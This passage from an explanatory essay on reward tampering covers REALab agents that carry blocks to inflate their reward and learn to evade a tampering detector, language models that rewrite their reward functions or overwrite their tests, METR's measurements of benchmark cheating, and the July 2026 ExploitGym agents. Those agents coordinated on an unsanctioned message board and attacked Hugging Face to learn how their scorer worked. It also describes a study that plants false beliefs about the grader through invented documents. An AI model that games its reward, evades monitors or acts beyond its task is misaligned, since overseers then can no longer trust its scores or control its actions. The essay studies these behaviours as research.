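| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent was probably accidental. The agent that read its reward from the blocks went straight to them and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The formal models predict this behaviour for a reward-seeker.

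The detector was a second network, trained to recognise tampering. On an agent it had not seen before, it caught every episode that contained tampering. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector was more than 50 per cent sure. The agent eventually learned to tamper without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes. The detector's perfect record came from an agent that had no reason to avoid it. (The tampering rates of the agents with ordinary rewards varied by about 20 per cent between training runs, so the difference between 78 and 84 means little.)

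### Rating one action while taking another

The approval agents learn from a supervisor who rates actions instead of rewarding results. A rating covers the action's long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to plan. It takes the action for which it expects to read the highest rating. The agent has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, but if the apples lead it past the blocks, it grabs them, because the next reading will be higher.

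Decoupled approval removes this incentive too. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The rating changes only how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

Suppose the supervisor gives "collect an apple" a rating of 1 and "push the block" a rating of 0, and that pushing adds 10 to the reading. An ordinary approval agent reads 1 after collecting and 10 after pushing, so it learns to push. A decoupled agent that pushes with probability p reads, on average,

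- 1 + 10p when it asks about collecting
- 10p when it asks about pushing

Collecting is ahead by 1 for any value of p, so the agent learns to collect. Uesato and colleagues prove that for policy gradients, which are learning methods that adjust the policy directly, the average update is the same as it would have been with honest ratings.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real situations. An assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good, which raises the rating of that one action. If pushing the block added 10 only to ratings of pushing, the average reading would be 1 for collecting and 10p for pushing. The agent would still learn to collect if p started below 0.1, but would learn to push if p started above 0.1. This example is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that their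 method can still work in such cases when the agent rarely chooses the self-promoting action.

The method also needs a supervisor who can accurately rate actions that nobody has taken. In the experiment, the ratings came from the network of the agent that had already learned the task with a secure reward. Decoupled approval can therefore pass on a known solution through a channel the agent can corrupt, but the experiment does not show where accurate ratings would come from for an unsolved task.

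### Language models and the programs that score them

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader often supplies the reward.

Some researchers have deliberately put the grader within a model's reach. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened in less than one per cent of trials, and that further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The review calls the training artificial and says the main uncertainty is whether models would do this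 under natural conditions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a model in training has write access to the tests that score its code and overwrites them. The arrangement is meant to make the behaviour easy to study, and the paper notes that denying the model write access would usually be a simpler remedy.

Models also game their scores when nobody has set out to make them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task disallowed as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup.

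| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and it believes from other benchmarks that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The figures differ so much because they depend on whether METR counts a passing score as a success when the model didn't solve the task. The draughts machine's owners face the same choice when they decide whether a photograph of a won game counts as a win.

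The cheating doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was pursuing reward. METR was testing a finished model, so its scores weren't used to train it. METR adds that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* warns against assuming that faulty rewards in training caused such behaviour. It speculates that the behaviour could also come from training a model to be eager to satisfy people, using conversations that offer nothing to game.

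### What the agents wanted in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and intended them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

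According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, and stealing answers seemed to matter less. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Much of their effort was a response to their belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included such a check.

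AIXI's formula fits this behaviour poorly. An agent's run on ExploitGym ended once it had submitted its work, so it would never receive its score as a percept. Some agents also gathered information for the others by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and several crashed or ended their own runs this way. A few of these agents had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would reject their work whatever they did. But METR also found a general inclination to help "peers", and many agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

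METR's evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their actions. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

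### Turner's objection

Before any of this evidence from language models existed, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against treating trained networks as small versions of AIXI. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he accepts that AIXI would seize its reward channel but denies that real systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

His argument is about what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after each action is

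new weights = old weights + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in situation s, r is the reward, and α sets the size of the step. The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces the action. The formula does not require the network to predict, represent or want r.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time. Those computations are probably about rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it want to do so again and care less about rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button.

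Suppose the draughts machine's owners train a network on 200 games, then stop the training and cut the reward cable. The network would go on playing as before, because the reward was used only in training. AIXI, by contrast, would receive a 0 after every win and start looking for a way to get the 1s back.

Turner also answers two common arguments for the opposite view. One is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that seek it. He replies that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly want other things. The other relies on theorems like the one for Q-learning, which guarantee that a learner will find the best policy for a given reward if it keeps trying every action in every state. A robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real machines.

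He defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

REALab's standard agent seems to fit this definition, since it left the apples to move the blocks. Turner's argument allows for that result, though, because he accepts that an agent that hits its reward button early in training will learn to hit it again. The blocks were within reach from the start, and moving them raised the agent's observed return to roughly 300 times the normal level. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. He later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, while the standard agent used a form of Q-learning. But the ordinary approval agent trained by policy gradient tampered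 in 18 per cent of episodes, three times the accidental rate, so the choice of algorithm doesn't fully explain the tampering.

REALab's tampering rates cannot show whether the network represented its reward or had only learned a habit of carrying blocks. One test would be to freeze the trained network and stop the blocks from affecting its readings, since a network with only the habit would keep carrying them.

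### Replies to Turner

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The reply is most convincing for agents that plan. A program that searches possible actions for the one with the highest predicted reward works much as AIXI does, regardless of what its training reinforced. Turner himself suspects that the amount of such searching at run time matters most.

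Part of the dispute is about words. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent steers towards from the measure of success that shapes its learning. Once training stops, the agent still chooses actions, but the measure no longer changes the agent. Reward can therefore be the target of the training algorithm without being the target of the network it produces. This supports Turner's position, but it doesn't settle which states the network will steer towards.

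A stronger reply is that a language model has already read a great deal about reward, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore have thoughts about reward early in that training, which Turner had argued a network lacks. If it happens to reason about its grader and then scores well, the update strengthens that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to emerge from ordinary training.

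### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues the task and a model that seeks the grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards the task. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of a model different false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

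The documents give the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted the same. A change in its behaviour then didn't reveal whom it was trying to please. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

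They applied the test to two versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In another test, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 points on average and the trained version's by 86.

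These results indicate that at least some trained networks represent the source of their reward, and that their beliefs about it change what they do. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of graders, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The later version of o3 comes close to meeting Turner's definition. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, leaving the task unfinished although the documents said that the leadership wanted it finished. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made both copies more honest by mentioning honesty so often. That cannot explain the difference between the copies, because their documents mentioned honesty equally often.

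The test doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. It also concerns the grader's preferences rather than the number the grader sends. A draughts machine could learn to play in whatever style its scoring program favours without ever touching the register that holds its reward. Turner now similarly distinguishes finding an unintended way to score well from trying to control the reward signal itself, and he regards almost all the cheating seen in language models as finding unintended ways to score well.

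The July agents came closer to that line, because they tried to interfere with the scoring itself. But many of them had impossible tasks, so they could not choose to finish the task without the reward, and Turner's definition depends on that choice. A decisive experiment would give a model a task it can finish and a reward signal it can reach, and make it give up one to get the other. Even if the model always chose the signal, Cohen's further claim that an advanced agent would defend its reward device against people would remain open.
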